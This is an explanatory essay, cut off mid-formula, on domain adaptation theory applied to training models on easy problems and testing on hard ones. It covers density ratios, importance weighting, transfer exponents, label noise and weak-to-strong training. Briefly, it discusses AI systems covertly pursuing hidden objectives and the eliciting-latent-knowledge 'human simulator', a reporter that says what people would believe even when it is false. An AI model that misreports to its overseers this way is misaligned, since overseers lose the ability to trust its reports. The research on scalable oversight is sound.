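# Domain adaptation theory applied to shifts in problem difficulty

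## Easy training problems, hard test problems, and how learning theory describes them

Domain adaptation theory is the part of statistical learning theory about training on one kind of data and predicting on another. A typical case is a spam filter that is trained on one person's mail and then sorts someone else's. Applied to problem difficulty, the theory bears on whether a model trained on labels for easy problems will answer hard problems correctly, which matters in practice when people can label only the easy ones reliably.

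Hard problems are difficult for people to label correctly. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) notes that PhD holders and PhD students can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialized physics questions wrong, even though the questions have objective answers. A model trained on such labels may learn some of the mistakes. School-level questions are cheaper to label, and their labels contain fewer errors. This makes it appealing to accept a *difficulty shift*, which means training on problems of low difficulty and testing on problems of higher difficulty.

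Hard problems also get reliable labels when a machine can check the answers. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), several independent proof checkers accepted a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, about a day after its release. Developers can train directly on a checker's verdicts by giving a reward of 1 to an answer that passes and 0 to one that fails. However, the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this works only for outputs that can be objectively verified.

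So the question matters most where no checker exists. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their main case is estimating how likely a new AI system is to be covertly pursuing a hidden objective, based on many experiments whose errors are correlated. One option they discuss is to train on tasks that are easier to supervise and trust the model to generalize. If nobody can grade the real task, nobody can directly measure whether the model generalized. A theoretical guarantee would be very useful here if it bounded the error on hard problems using only quantities people can measure without knowing the answers.

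Problems that people can supervise easily may still be hard, however. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Ansh Radhakrishnan suggests that designing secure cryptographic protocols may be just as difficult as making advanced AI safe, and that people have made more progress on the protocols. Radhakrishnan would rather train models on hard domains that people can supervise well, and hope for transfer to other domains, than rely on transfer from easy problems to hard ones, but acknowledges that transfer across difficulty will eventually be necessary.

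### Adding longer numbers

A very small example can illustrate most of the theory. A learner sees sums of numbers with up to three digits, with their answers, and then has to add five-digit numbers. There are a million ordered pairs of training numbers (0 to 999 for each) and 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers. The example is useful because anyone can compute the right answer to every hard problem without a learned model, and so measure the learner's error exactly.

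Researchers use addition in the same way. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) describes the usual experiment, in which a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) is trained on sums up to a fixed length and then tested on longer ones. If it is trained on addition alone, it fails on the longer sums. The closest published match to the example here is Shintani's *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026), in which a tiny transformer was trained on all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The model got 92% of the two-digit sums right, but only about 0.02% of three-digit sums of the simplest kind, with no carry into the hundreds. Missing rules can't explain this failure, because column addition has only 200 local rules, each of which maps two digits and an incoming carry to one digit and an outgoing carry, and the training sums contain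 all of them.

### Distributions, rules and risk

A *distribution* assigns a probability to every input, here to every pair of numbers. The source distribution S produces the easy training problems, and the target distribution T produces the hard test problems. In the example, S picks both numbers uniformly from 0 to 999, and T picks both uniformly from 10,000 to 99,999. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. Here, the supports of S and T share no pairs. A *labeling rule*, written f, gives the correct answer to each input, and here it is ordinary addition for both S and T.

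The learner does not know f. It has a *hypothesis class* H, the set of prediction rules from which it chooses, for instance all the functions that a neural network of a given size can compute. The *risk* of a rule h is its expected error on a distribution:

R_S(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] for x drawn from S,

and R_T(h) is the same thing for x drawn from T. Shintani's model had a risk of 0.08 on the two-digit sums and of nearly 1 on the three-digit ones.

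The simplest way to choose a rule is *empirical risk minimization*, which selects the rule in H that makes the fewest errors on the training sample. Several rules may tie, and the learner's *inductive bias* is whatever then leads it to select one over the others, such as the architecture, the training algorithm or a built-in preference for simple rules.

The theory also needs a measure of how rich H is, because if H can fit any set of labels, a good fit to the training data is no evidence that a rule will predict well on new data. The *VC dimension* of a class of yes-or-no rules is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines dividing a plane, it is 3, because lines can split some sets of three points in all eight ways but no set of four points in all sixteen.

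### The ordinary guarantee, and the step that fails

Suppose first that the test problems come from S as well, that H is finite, and that some rule in H is perfect. Fix an error level ε and call a rule bad if its risk is above ε. A random training example exposes a given bad rule with probability above ε. The rule therefore gets all m independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). To push that chance down to some small δ, the learner needs

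m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε

examples. With that many, every rule that fits the training data has risk at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million rules, and with ε and δ both at 0.01, 1,843 examples are enough. The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula at all, which is what makes the result so useful in ordinary machine learning.

Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, state the version for yes-or-no rules with VC dimension d, where no rule has to be perfect and H can be infinite. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

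R_S(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + √[(4/m)(d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ))],

where R̂_S(h) is the fraction of the m training examples that h gets wrong. The square root shrinks as the sample grows. With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 examples it is about 0.07. (Addition has more than two possible answers, but a yes-or-no version is easy to make: show the learner a sum with a proposed answer and ask whether it is right.)

Now suppose the test problems come from T, so a bad rule is one with R_T(h) above ε. The argument fails here because the training examples still come from S, and a bad rule gets each of them wrong with probability R_S(h), which can be zero. One example is the rule "add the numbers, then keep only the last four digits of the result". Two numbers of up to three digits add up to at most 1,998, so the rule is correct on all million training pairs. Two five-digit numbers add up to at least 20,000, so the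 rule is wrong on every test problem. Its risk is 0 on S and 1 on T. It fits every training sample, whatever the size of m, so if H contains it, more easy sums cannot rule it out.

The failure is a little harder to see in the VC version. The training error is an average over draws from S, so it converges to R_S(h) as the sample grows. T does not appear in the inequality, so a model can satisfy it with no training errors and a tiny square-root term and still get every hard problem wrong.

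### The domain adaptation problem

Domain adaptation theory tries to repair this by including T in the bound. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) set up the problem in the form that most later work follows. A domain is a distribution over inputs together with a labeling function, and the problem involves a source domain S and a target domain T. The learner gets plenty of labeled examples from S and little or no labeled data from T. In the standard case, its sample from T is entirely unlabeled. The goal is low risk on T.

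"A Theory of Learning from Different Domains" uses a spam filter as its running example. An email provider has a large collection of marked mail from current users (the source) and wants a filter for a new user (the target). The provider can see the new user's incoming mail, but none of it is marked yet. The paper addresses two questions: when a filter trained only on the source will do well on the target, and how best to mix in a few target labels once the new user starts marking messages. The first question matters most for difficulty shifts.

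Redko and colleagues treat domain adaptation as a kind of transfer learning, in which either the inputs or the task may change between training and use. Moving from detecting spam to detecting hoaxes for the same user changes the task. In domain adaptation the task stays the same and the inputs change, as when an algorithm trained to recognize fish in video of the Mediterranean has to recognize fish in the Indian Ocean, where related species look quite different.

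Easy and hard problems fit this setup fairly well. In the addition example, the learner has a million solved short sums and a list of unsolved long ones. It is realistic to assume an unlabeled sample, since people can often write down a hard question, or collect one from someone who needs the answer, without being able to solve it. However, the two distributions are much further apart than in the spam example. Two users' inboxes contain many of the same newsletters and scams, while a source of three-digit sums and a target of five-digit sums have no problems in common.

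### What counts as hard

Whether easy and hard problems can overlap in this way depends on how one measures difficulty, and researchers do not agree on a measure.

Researchers usually measure the difficulty of algorithmic tasks by problem size, which they can control exactly. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports on models trained to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. *DART* (2026) instead defines one problem as harder than another if its shortest solution is longer. It makes problems harder by enlarging them or by putting less information in the problem statement. Training below any size cutoff and testing above it ensures that no test problem occurred in training.

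Exam questions have no such obvious size. Hase and colleagues used seven measures of difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required (from remembering a fact to evaluating a claim), question length, answer length, the number of reasoning steps, and a measure based on how badly models predict the answer. They then had to choose where to separate easy questions from hard ones.

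| Questions | Measure | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (US school science) | School grade | 3 to 5 | 8 |
| ARC | Expert rating, 1 to 3 | 1 | 3 |
| MMLU (math and science subset) | School level | High school | College |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | Facts to combine | 1 to 2 | 4 to 5 |
| GSM8k (math word problems) | Steps in the solution | 2 to 3 | 6 to 11 |
| All sets with the measure | Question length, answer length or model-based score | Up to the 30th percentile | From the 70th percentile |

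These cutoffs are sensible, but they are also somewhat arbitrary, and in most rows a band of medium questions drops out altogether.

The human error rate is closer to what a supervisor cares about, but because error is a matter of chance, filtering by it doesn't cleanly separate easy problems from hard ones. Suppose a team collects training data by keeping every problem that three annotators all answer correctly. A problem that each annotator gets wrong a third of the time still passes with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. Hard problems would then be rarer in the training data than in the test data, but still present. This is much better for the theory than a clean split, because a rule that fails on hard problems may also make errors on the training data.

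Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates difficulty from the pattern of who answers what correctly. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, applied it with language models in the role of students. In the version they used, the Rasch model, each model j has an ability θ_j, each question i has a difficulty β_i, and the probability of a correct answer is

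P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_j − β_i))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 88% if the model's ability is two units above the difficulty and 12% if it is two units below. Kordi and colleagues estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from existing leaderboard results, such as those of 5,611 models on 1,170 ARC questions. They then sorted the questions in each of six sets into ten equal bins from easiest to hardest. Newer models not used in the fit also did steadily worse from the easiest bin to the hardest, so the difficulty scores seem to capture something real about what is hard for models.

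How hard a question is for models has little to do with human measures of difficulty. The strongest rank correlation that Kordi and colleagues found was 0.56, between estimated difficulty and answer length on a set of competition math problems. The correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on GSM8k but −0.08 on the competition problems. In the datasets they plotted, questions at each human difficulty level were spread about evenly over the ten bins of estimated difficulty. A training set of ARC questions from grades 3 to 5 would therefore look uniformly easy to a teacher but contain roughly as many questions from the hardest tenth for models as from the easiest. Splitting training and test data by school grade produces a large difficulty shift as measured by grade, but hardly any as measured by item response theory. This makes comparisons between experiments risky, because a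 good result on "hard" questions may come from training data that already included questions that were hard for the model.

Measuring difficulty by error rates or item response theory also requires an answer key. These measures therefore work for research on questions with known answers, but not for picking out the problems that nobody can label. For those, a supervisor has to rely on size, subject, grade level or an expert's guess.

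Even when difficulty is defined by problem size, one must still choose how to write the problem down. Shintani's model trained on strings such as 49+07=056. When it was tested on the same sums with an extra leading zero on each number and on the answer, as in 049+007=0056, its accuracy fell from 92% to 0.08%. The two versions are the same arithmetic problem and equally easy for a person, but the model receives only strings of characters, and the strings with extra zeros lie entirely outside the support of the training data.

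## What it means for hard problems to lie outside the training data

Sums written with extra leading zeros, which Shintani's model almost always got wrong, are problems that the target T can produce and the source S cannot. The two distributions have *overlap* if every problem that T can produce also has positive probability under S. This condition is called absolute continuity in measure theory, positivity in causal inference and support overlap in importance sampling (*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, 2025).

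The *density ratio* measures how well the source covers each problem. It is

w(x) = T(x) / S(x),

where S(x) and T(x) are the probabilities of problem x, or the densities if inputs are continuous. A ratio of 500 means that the problem is 500 times as common in the test data as in the training data. Where T(x) is positive and S(x) is zero, the ratio is infinite.

### From source risk to target risk

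Suppose that the correct answers are the same under both distributions, and let err(x) be 1 if the rule h gets problem x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Then

R_T(h) = Σ T(x) err(x) = Σ S(x) w(x) err(x) ≤ W · R_S(h),

where W is the largest value of w. The second step multiplies and divides by S(x), so it needs S(x) to be positive wherever T(x) is. Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, derive the same inequality for squared error by this change of measure. The idea is simple: if no problem is more than W times as common in the target, then mistakes that are rare in the source cannot be very common in the target.

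Suppose instead that 0.1% of the training problems in the addition example are five-digit sums and the rest have up to three digits, while the target is half long sums and half short ones. A long sum then has a weight of 0.5/0.001 = 500, and a short one has a weight of 0.5/0.999, or about 0.5. The rule that keeps only the last four digits fails on every long sum and no short one, so its risk is 0.1% on S and 50% on T. The risk grows by a factor of exactly 500, the maximum weight, so the inequality cannot be improved without further assumptions.

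The counting argument that failed when all the training sums were short works when there is overlap. A rule with target risk above ε must now have source risk above ε/W, so learning is possible but needs W ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples. For a million rules, with W = 500 and ε and δ both at 0.01, that is about 921,000 examples instead of 1,843.

### Importance weighting

A learner that knows the ratios can also correct for them directly, by counting each training error w(x) times. The weighted error on m training problems is

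R̂_w(h) = (1/m) Σ w(x_i) err(x_i),

and its expected value is exactly R_T(h). This is *importance weighting*. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, applied it to fitting statistical models, and showed that it matters when the model class does not contain the true rule. If a straight line has to approximate a curve, the best line for the easy end is not the best line for the hard end, and weighting moves the fit toward the hard end. If the class does contain the true rule, ordinary unweighted fitting normally finds it anyway, given enough data. Weighting also does little to choose among rules that fit the training data perfectly, because a rule with no errors has a weighted error of zero whatever the weights are.

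The cost of weighting is variance. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, showed that the weights have mean 1 under S and variance d₂ − 1, where d₂ is the mean of the squared weights. In the addition example,

d₂ = 0.999 × 0.5005² + 0.001 × 500² ≈ 250.

Dividing the number of training problems by d₂ gives a rough *effective sample size*, which is about 40 for 10,000 problems. It is this small because roughly ten long sums carry half of the total weight, so an error on one of them raises the estimated risk by 5 percentage points. If a rule gets half of the long sums wrong and all the short ones right, its target risk is 25%, and the weighted estimate of that risk has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. With 10,000 problems drawn directly from T, the standard error would be 0.4 points.

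For a finite class, Cortes and colleagues' bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R_T(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2WL/(3m) + √(2d₂L/m), where L = ln(|H|/δ).

With a million rules, δ = 0.01 and the 10,000 training problems above, the last two terms add up to 1.57. Since no risk can exceed 1, the bound is useless here. It takes about a million training problems to bring those terms down to 0.1. A better proof would not remove the dependence on d₂, because the paper also proves a lower bound on the error. If H contains a rule that is always wrong, then with at least some fixed probability the weighted estimate is off by √((d₂ − 1)/(4m)) or more for some rule in H.

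People often cap large weights. Capping at 50 in the addition example would make the estimate much less noisy, but would also count errors on long sums at a tenth of their true importance. In one of Cortes and colleagues' experiments, capping the largest 1% of the weights made the learned classifier worse.

If the share of long sums in the training data falls from 0.1% to zero, the weight of a long sum becomes a positive number divided by zero, which is undefined, and every short sum has a weight of exactly 0.5. As the sample grows, the weighted error converges to half the risk on short sums, and errors on long sums contribute nothing. The last-four-digits rule then has an estimated risk of 0 but a true target risk of 50%. No other weights can help, because the rule makes no errors on the training data.

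This failure is easy to miss because a program that computes weights only for the training problems never divides by zero. All its weights are equal, so the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives the full 10,000. The only symptom is that the weights average 0.5 instead of 1, and the common practice of rescaling them removes even that. In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) therefore explicitly require S(x) to be at least some ε > 0 for every x that the target can produce. Otherwise, they note, importance weighting does not apply without modification.

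### Rare, nearby and remote hard problems

*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between test data outside the training data's support and test data with the same support but different frequencies. Rare hard problems are within the support, and the solution for them is more data. Hard problems that never occur in training can differ a lot from one another, depending on how far they are from the training data.

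Suppose the training sums use numbers from 0 to 999 and the test sums use numbers from 1,000 to 1,100. The ranges don't overlap, yet the last-four-digits rule gets every test sum right because every answer is below 10,000. More generally, suppose the true function and the learned function each change by at most L per unit of distance, and a test input lies within distance r of a training input where the learned function is off by at most e. Then the learned function is off by at most e + 2Lr on the test input. This bound is useful when r is small, even though the density ratio is infinite. Kalavasis and colleagues give an example in which the source is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target is uniform between 1 and 2. The ratio is infinite over the whole target, but a prediction at 1.01 is much safer than one at 1.99.

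Whether two inputs are near each other depends on how the model represents them. The numbers 999 and 1,000 differ by only one, but written as strings of characters they have different lengths and no digits in common.

Hard problems may also vary in ways that easy ones do not. If we pad every number to five digits, a pair of numbers has ten digit positions, and four of them are always zero in the short sums. The training data then contains no information about how the answer depends on those four positions, however many short sums it includes. The same problem arises with equations that have a second unknown, if every equation in the training data has only one. When the answer depends on the new dimension, it does not help that a hard problem is close to the training data in all the others.

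### Why overlap is unlikely when problems have many features

Researchers in causal inference have long thought about overlap, because they compare people who received a treatment with people who did not and need the two groups to be comparable. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) studies *strict overlap*, which means that the probability of treatment given a person's recorded characteristics always lies between some η and 1 − η. This is equivalent to bounding the density ratio between the groups from above and below.

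Their results carry over if the two groups are easy and hard problems in equal numbers. Under strict overlap, no classifier can tell which group a problem came from with accuracy above 1 − η. So if some classifier is 99% accurate, the density ratio or its inverse must reach at least 99 somewhere. A perfect classifier is trivial to build for many difficulty shifts. For example, counting digits separates three-digit sums from five-digit ones, and measuring length separates any dataset that researchers split by length.

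Small differences between easy and hard problems add up even when no single feature separates the two groups cleanly. Suppose each of many independent features occurs in 50% of easy problems and 57% of hard ones. Guessing a problem's group from one such feature is right only 53.5% of the time. But each feature that is present multiplies the density ratio by 1.14, so with 48 features, a problem that has all of them is 539 times as common among hard problems as among easy ones. With 285 features, the mean squared weight is about 250, as in the addition example, and 10,000 training problems are again worth about 40. D'Amour and colleagues prove more generally that, under strict overlap, the average amount of new information each feature gives about group membership must shrink toward zero as the number of features grows.

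Overlap can still hold if the groups differ in only a few features, or only through some simple summary of them, so some methods first look for features that easy and hard problems share. Another common response in causal inference is *trimming*, or dropping the people who have no counterpart in the other group. By one of D'Amour and colleagues' formulas, if the best classifier can tell the groups apart with 99.9% accuracy, at most 2% of the data can have a probability between 5% and 95% of belonging to a given group, so trimming to that range discards at least 98% of the data. For difficulty shifts, trimming also defeats the purpose, because it drops the hard problems without easy counterparts, which are the ones people need help with.

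### Almost every long text is new

A problem can be missing from the training sample without being outside the support of the training distribution. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 different texts of 100 words, so almost any new text of that length is missing from every training set, whether it is easy or hard. This does not by itself prevent learning. If 10,000 training examples are drawn from the million short sums, about 99% of new short sums are missing from the sample, but the ordinary guarantee still covers them because they come from the same distribution.

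For text, however, support in the raw input is too lenient a test in some cases and too strict in others. Suppose a source produces five-digit sums with a total probability of one in a trillion, and they make up half of the target's problems. Overlap holds, but these sums have a weight of 500 billion, and no realistic training set would contain one. Overlap can also fail just because the target writes the same sums with a few leading zeros that the source never uses. A better test would depend on which differences between easy and hard problems matter for the rules that the learner might choose.

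### Unbounded ratios

Some work that relaxes the bounded-ratio assumption still uses the ratio but lets it grow without limit. An unbounded ratio can be harmless if large values are rare enough. In *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, Xu, Yu and Huang (2025) give an example in which the source has density e^(−x) for positive x and the target has density xe^(−x). The ratio is x, which is unbounded, but its mean square under the source is only 2. By the rule of thumb above, 10,000 training points are therefore worth about 5,000, far more than in the addition example, even though the ratio there never exceeds 500.

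Cortes and colleagues had already shown that a finite mean squared weight is enough for a guarantee, although with m training points the error shrinks like m^(−3/8) instead of m^(−1/2). In their experiment, the easy and hard data came from mixtures of bell curves with different centers. Weighting worked well when the spread of the easy data was 0.75 times that of the hard data. At 0.3 times, the mean squared weight was infinite and the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training points.

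All of this assumes that someone knows the ratio. Xu and colleagues estimate it from unlabeled problems of both kinds. They also show that a model trained on the source without weights does well on the target if large values of the ratio are rare enough. In their simulations, such a model sometimes did better than one trained with weights from the true ratio.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, get around the infinite values by comparing the target with a mixture of both distributions:

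φ(x) = T(x) / [(1 − α)S(x) + αT(x)].

This relative ratio cannot exceed 1/α, so it is easier to estimate. They then truncate the estimate and convert it back with w = (1 − α)φ/(1 − αφ). On a problem that the source never produces, φ is exactly 1/α and the conversion divides by zero. Truncation gives a large finite weight instead, but there are no training problems to apply it to. Liu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the ratio exists and has a finite moment of order above 2. Xu and colleagues likewise assume that the target's support lies inside the source's.

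### Transfer exponents

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, do without the ratio by comparing neighborhoods instead of single points. Their *transfer exponent* is the smallest γ for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

S(B) ≥ C · T(B) · (r/Δ)^γ

for every ball B of radius r around a target point, where Δ is the diameter of the input space. A bounded ratio gives γ = 0. Now let the source be uniform on a square and the target uniform on a line through it. The line has probability zero under S, so there is no density ratio. But a small ball around a point on the line has target probability proportional to r and source probability proportional to r², so γ = 1, and a method that predicts from nearby training points still works.

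*Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (Wang, Deb and Mukherjee, 2025) extends this to targets that lie close to a lower-dimensional surface inside the source's support. By its formula, 10,000 training points from the square give about the same accuracy as 1,000 from the line, up to constants, when the function's slope is bounded.

Easy-to-hard transfer usually goes in the less favorable direction. If part of the target lies outside the source's support, or the target has more dimensions than the source, the exponent γ is infinite and more source labels bring almost no benefit. This holds even for hard problems just outside the support, because a small enough ball around each one contains no training data. The exponent describes how fast error falls as data accumulates, so it does not distinguish a small permanent error from a large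 one.

Later work on the same kind of local method uses a different measure but reaches the same conclusion. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, replaces the exponent, which becomes infinite when inputs have no upper limit, with the target average of S(x)^(−γ). That average is also infinite for every positive γ if the target can produce problems where the source density is zero. Assuming a smoother function does not help much either, since *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) proves that no number of bounded derivatives makes up for poor coverage.

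Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, bring in the hypothesis class, and this is the change that matters most for difficulty shifts. They call ρ a transfer exponent if some constant C satisfies

E_T(h)^ρ ≤ C · E_S(h) for every h in H,

where E_S(h) and E_T(h) are the amounts by which h's risk exceeds the best in the class. With C = 1 and ρ = 2, a rule within 0.0001 of the best on easy problems is within 0.01 of the best on hard ones. As *Help Me Help You* (2024) points out, a bounded density ratio is the special case in which ρ = 1 and C = W.

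The supports can now be completely separate. In Hanneke and Kpotufe's example, the source points lie on one sphere and the target points on another with the same center but a different radius. Each rule in H divides space with a plane through that center, so it labels a point by its direction alone. Its error is therefore the same on both spheres, and ρ = C = 1.

| Work | Condition | Must the density ratio exist? |
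|---|---|---|
| Cortes and colleagues | Finite maximum or mean square of the ratio | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Large values of the ratio are rare | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Finite moment of the ratio above order 2 | Yes |
| Zamolodtchikov | Finite target average of S(x)^(−γ) for some γ > 0 | Yes, by implication |
| Kpotufe and Martinet | Enough source probability near target points | No, but the target must lie inside the source's support |
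| Wang and colleagues | Target near a surface inside the source's support | No, but the target must lie inside the source's support |
| Hanneke and Kpotufe | Low source error implies low target error for every rule in H | No, and the supports may be separate |

Only the last condition, a finite transfer exponent, can hold for three-digit training sums and five-digit test sums, and whether it does depends on H. If H contains both ordinary addition and the last-four-digits rule, no finite ρ and C will work, because the last-four-digits rule has zero error on the source and is wrong on the whole target. Removing that rule and every other rule like it could make the exponent finite. But the labels on easy problems give no reason to remove it, and measuring E_T(h) requires answers to the hard problems. Kalavasis and colleagues make the related criticism that the transfer exponent is an interesting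 assumption but does not indicate when transfer is possible.

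## Whether the problems change or the labels do

The guarantees based on density ratios assume that a problem has the same correct answer whether it comes from the source S or the target T. This is called *covariate shift*. The joint probability of a problem x and a label y is P(x) · P(y | x), and covariate shift changes only P(x), the mix of problems. *Concept shift* changes P(y | x), the rule linking a problem to its label.

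Difficulty shift is pure covariate shift if the labels are always the correct answers. Addition follows the same rule for five digits as for three, and a physics question has the same correct answer whether or not anyone can find it. But models are often trained on a *supervisor's labels*, which come from a human or a weaker model and may match the correct answers on easy problems but not on hard ones. In that case there is concept shift between the labels and the truth.

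The supervisor also follows a single rule at every difficulty, which is to give the answer this supervisor would give. Predicting the supervisor's labels on hard problems is therefore a covariate shift problem too. Concept shift occurs when the labels follow the supervisor's rule but the goal is to predict the true answers.

### A supervisor who errs only on hard problems

Suppose a supervisor answers every easy yes-or-no question correctly and gets 30% of the hard ones wrong, always the same 30%. One model has learned to predict the supervisor's answers, and another has learned to predict the correct answers.

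| | Easy labels | Supervisor's hard labels | Correct hard answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that predicts the supervisor | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Model that predicts the truth | 100% | 70% | 100% |

No amount of easy data can distinguish the two models. Testing them against the supervisor's labels for hard problems does, but it ranks them in the wrong order. A team that ran this test would conclude that the first model generalizes perfectly and the second fails on hard problems.

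Adding hard problems to the training data has the same effect if the supervisor labels them. If 1% of the training problems are hard, the truthful model's answers differ from 0.3% of the labels. A sample of 1,000 training problems has a 95% chance of including at least one such label, in which case empirical risk minimization picks the model that predicts the supervisor's labels. The added problems provide the overlap that importance weighting needs, but some of their labels are wrong.

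In a footnote, Ansh Radhakrishnan suggests that supervision might still work well if people label only the examples they are very confident about. This removes most of the concept shift if their confidence is justified, but it leaves a covariate shift in which the hardest problems have no labels.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

These two models have names in AI safety research. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Another, the reporter, answers questions about the situation, such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on scenarios simple enough for them to judge from the video, then want to rely on it in complicated scenarios, where someone may have tampered with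 the camera.

The *direct translator* is a reporter that translates the predictor's internal model of the situation into human terms. The *human simulator* instead answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. On the training scenarios the two give identical answers. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

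Any systematic error in the training labels favors the human simulator, because only the simulator reproduces the error. If the labels contain no errors, the choice depends on inductive bias, and Christiano and colleagues see no guarantee that it favors the direct translator. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. People in this world see only objects, each made of many cells. A direct translator must store the full cell pattern of each object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the rules people use to reason about the objects grow more slowly. For large enough objects, the human simulator can be the simpler function, so a learner biased toward simple functions would learn it.

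Christiano and colleagues are more optimistic about label errors than about inductive bias. They suggest penalizing only answers that a person is confident are wrong, training an AI critic to point out how a person might be mistaken, and rechecking the few examples that most influence the reporter. But if 10,000 examples are enough to learn the direct translator, they estimate that the learner can tolerate only an error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

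Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make this more formal with two theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their running example of difficulty shift is a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct, then must judge code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to spot.

The first theorem applies when the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern. Every agent that remains optimal under all changes of distribution then simulates the evaluator. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since "optimal" means earning the most reward from the evaluator, and an honest agent loses reward whenever the evaluator is wrong. A real model with limited training may fall short of that optimum, and so may not copy all the mistakes.

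The second theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but does make them elsewhere. It shows only that training *may* produce the simulator. It applies to training methods that do not favor one optimal agent over another, so it does not cover a method with the right inductive bias.

### Random and systematic errors

Knowing that a supervisor gets 30% of hard problems wrong is not enough to predict how much harm the labels do. Suppose first that the errors are random, so that the label on any hard yes-or-no question is wrong with probability η, whatever the question. A rule with true risk R disagrees with a label if exactly one of them is wrong, so

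Pr(rule disagrees with label) = R(1 − η) + (1 − R)η = η + (1 − 2η)R.

If the noise rate η is below one half, a rule's rate of disagreement with the noisy labels increases with its true risk R, so the rule that disagrees least with them also has the lowest true risk. With η = 0.3, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the labels and a rule with a true risk of 10% disagrees with 34%. The noise shrinks the gap between them from 10 percentage points to 4.

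In general, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2η. Sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the smaller gap takes roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels. That is 6.25 times as many for η = 0.3 and 100 times for η = 0.45.

The counting argument for finite classes gives a similar answer. Take labeled problems from T, and compare the true rule with a bad rule whose risk is above ε. On each problem where they differ, the label agrees with the true rule with probability 1 − η. The chance that the bad rule matches at least as many of the m labels as the true one is at most e^(−mε(1−2η)²/2), so

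m ≥ 2 ln(|H|/δ) / (ε(1 − 2η)²)

labels are enough. For a million rules, with ε and δ both at 0.01 and η = 0.3, that is about 23,000 labels, compared with 1,843 clean ones. The extra factor of 2 reflects the fact that a single mistake no longer eliminates a rule.

Now suppose that the errors are systematic, as in the table. The labels are always wrong on some questions and always right on the others, with an average error rate that is still 30%. The true rule disagrees with 30% of the labels and the supervisor's rule disagrees with none, so more data only makes the learner more likely to choose the supervisor's rule if H contains it. The chance of error needs to be below one half on each question, not just on average.

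Taking the majority answer from more annotators reduces independent random errors but not errors from shared misconceptions. If nine annotators are each wrong on 30% of the questions, the majority is wrong on about 10% when their errors are random and independent, and on 30% when they all share the same misconceptions.

Random errors on hard problems can be much less harmful than having no hard problems at all. Suppose two rules agree on every easy question and give opposite answers to every hard one, and one of them is correct. We cannot tell which from easy questions, even with a billion clean labels. With 50 hard labels that contain 30% random errors, the wrong rule has about a 0.2% chance of matching at least half of them. If the errors were systematic but equally frequent, the correct rule would usually still match more labels than this wrong rule, but not more than the supervisor's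 own rule.

Experts presumably make errors of both kinds. A slip in a long calculation is close to random, while a false belief about physics affects every question that depends on it.

### Weak-to-strong training

The best-known experiments on this problem use a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured the result by the share of the performance gap that the larger model, or student, recovered:

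(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy),

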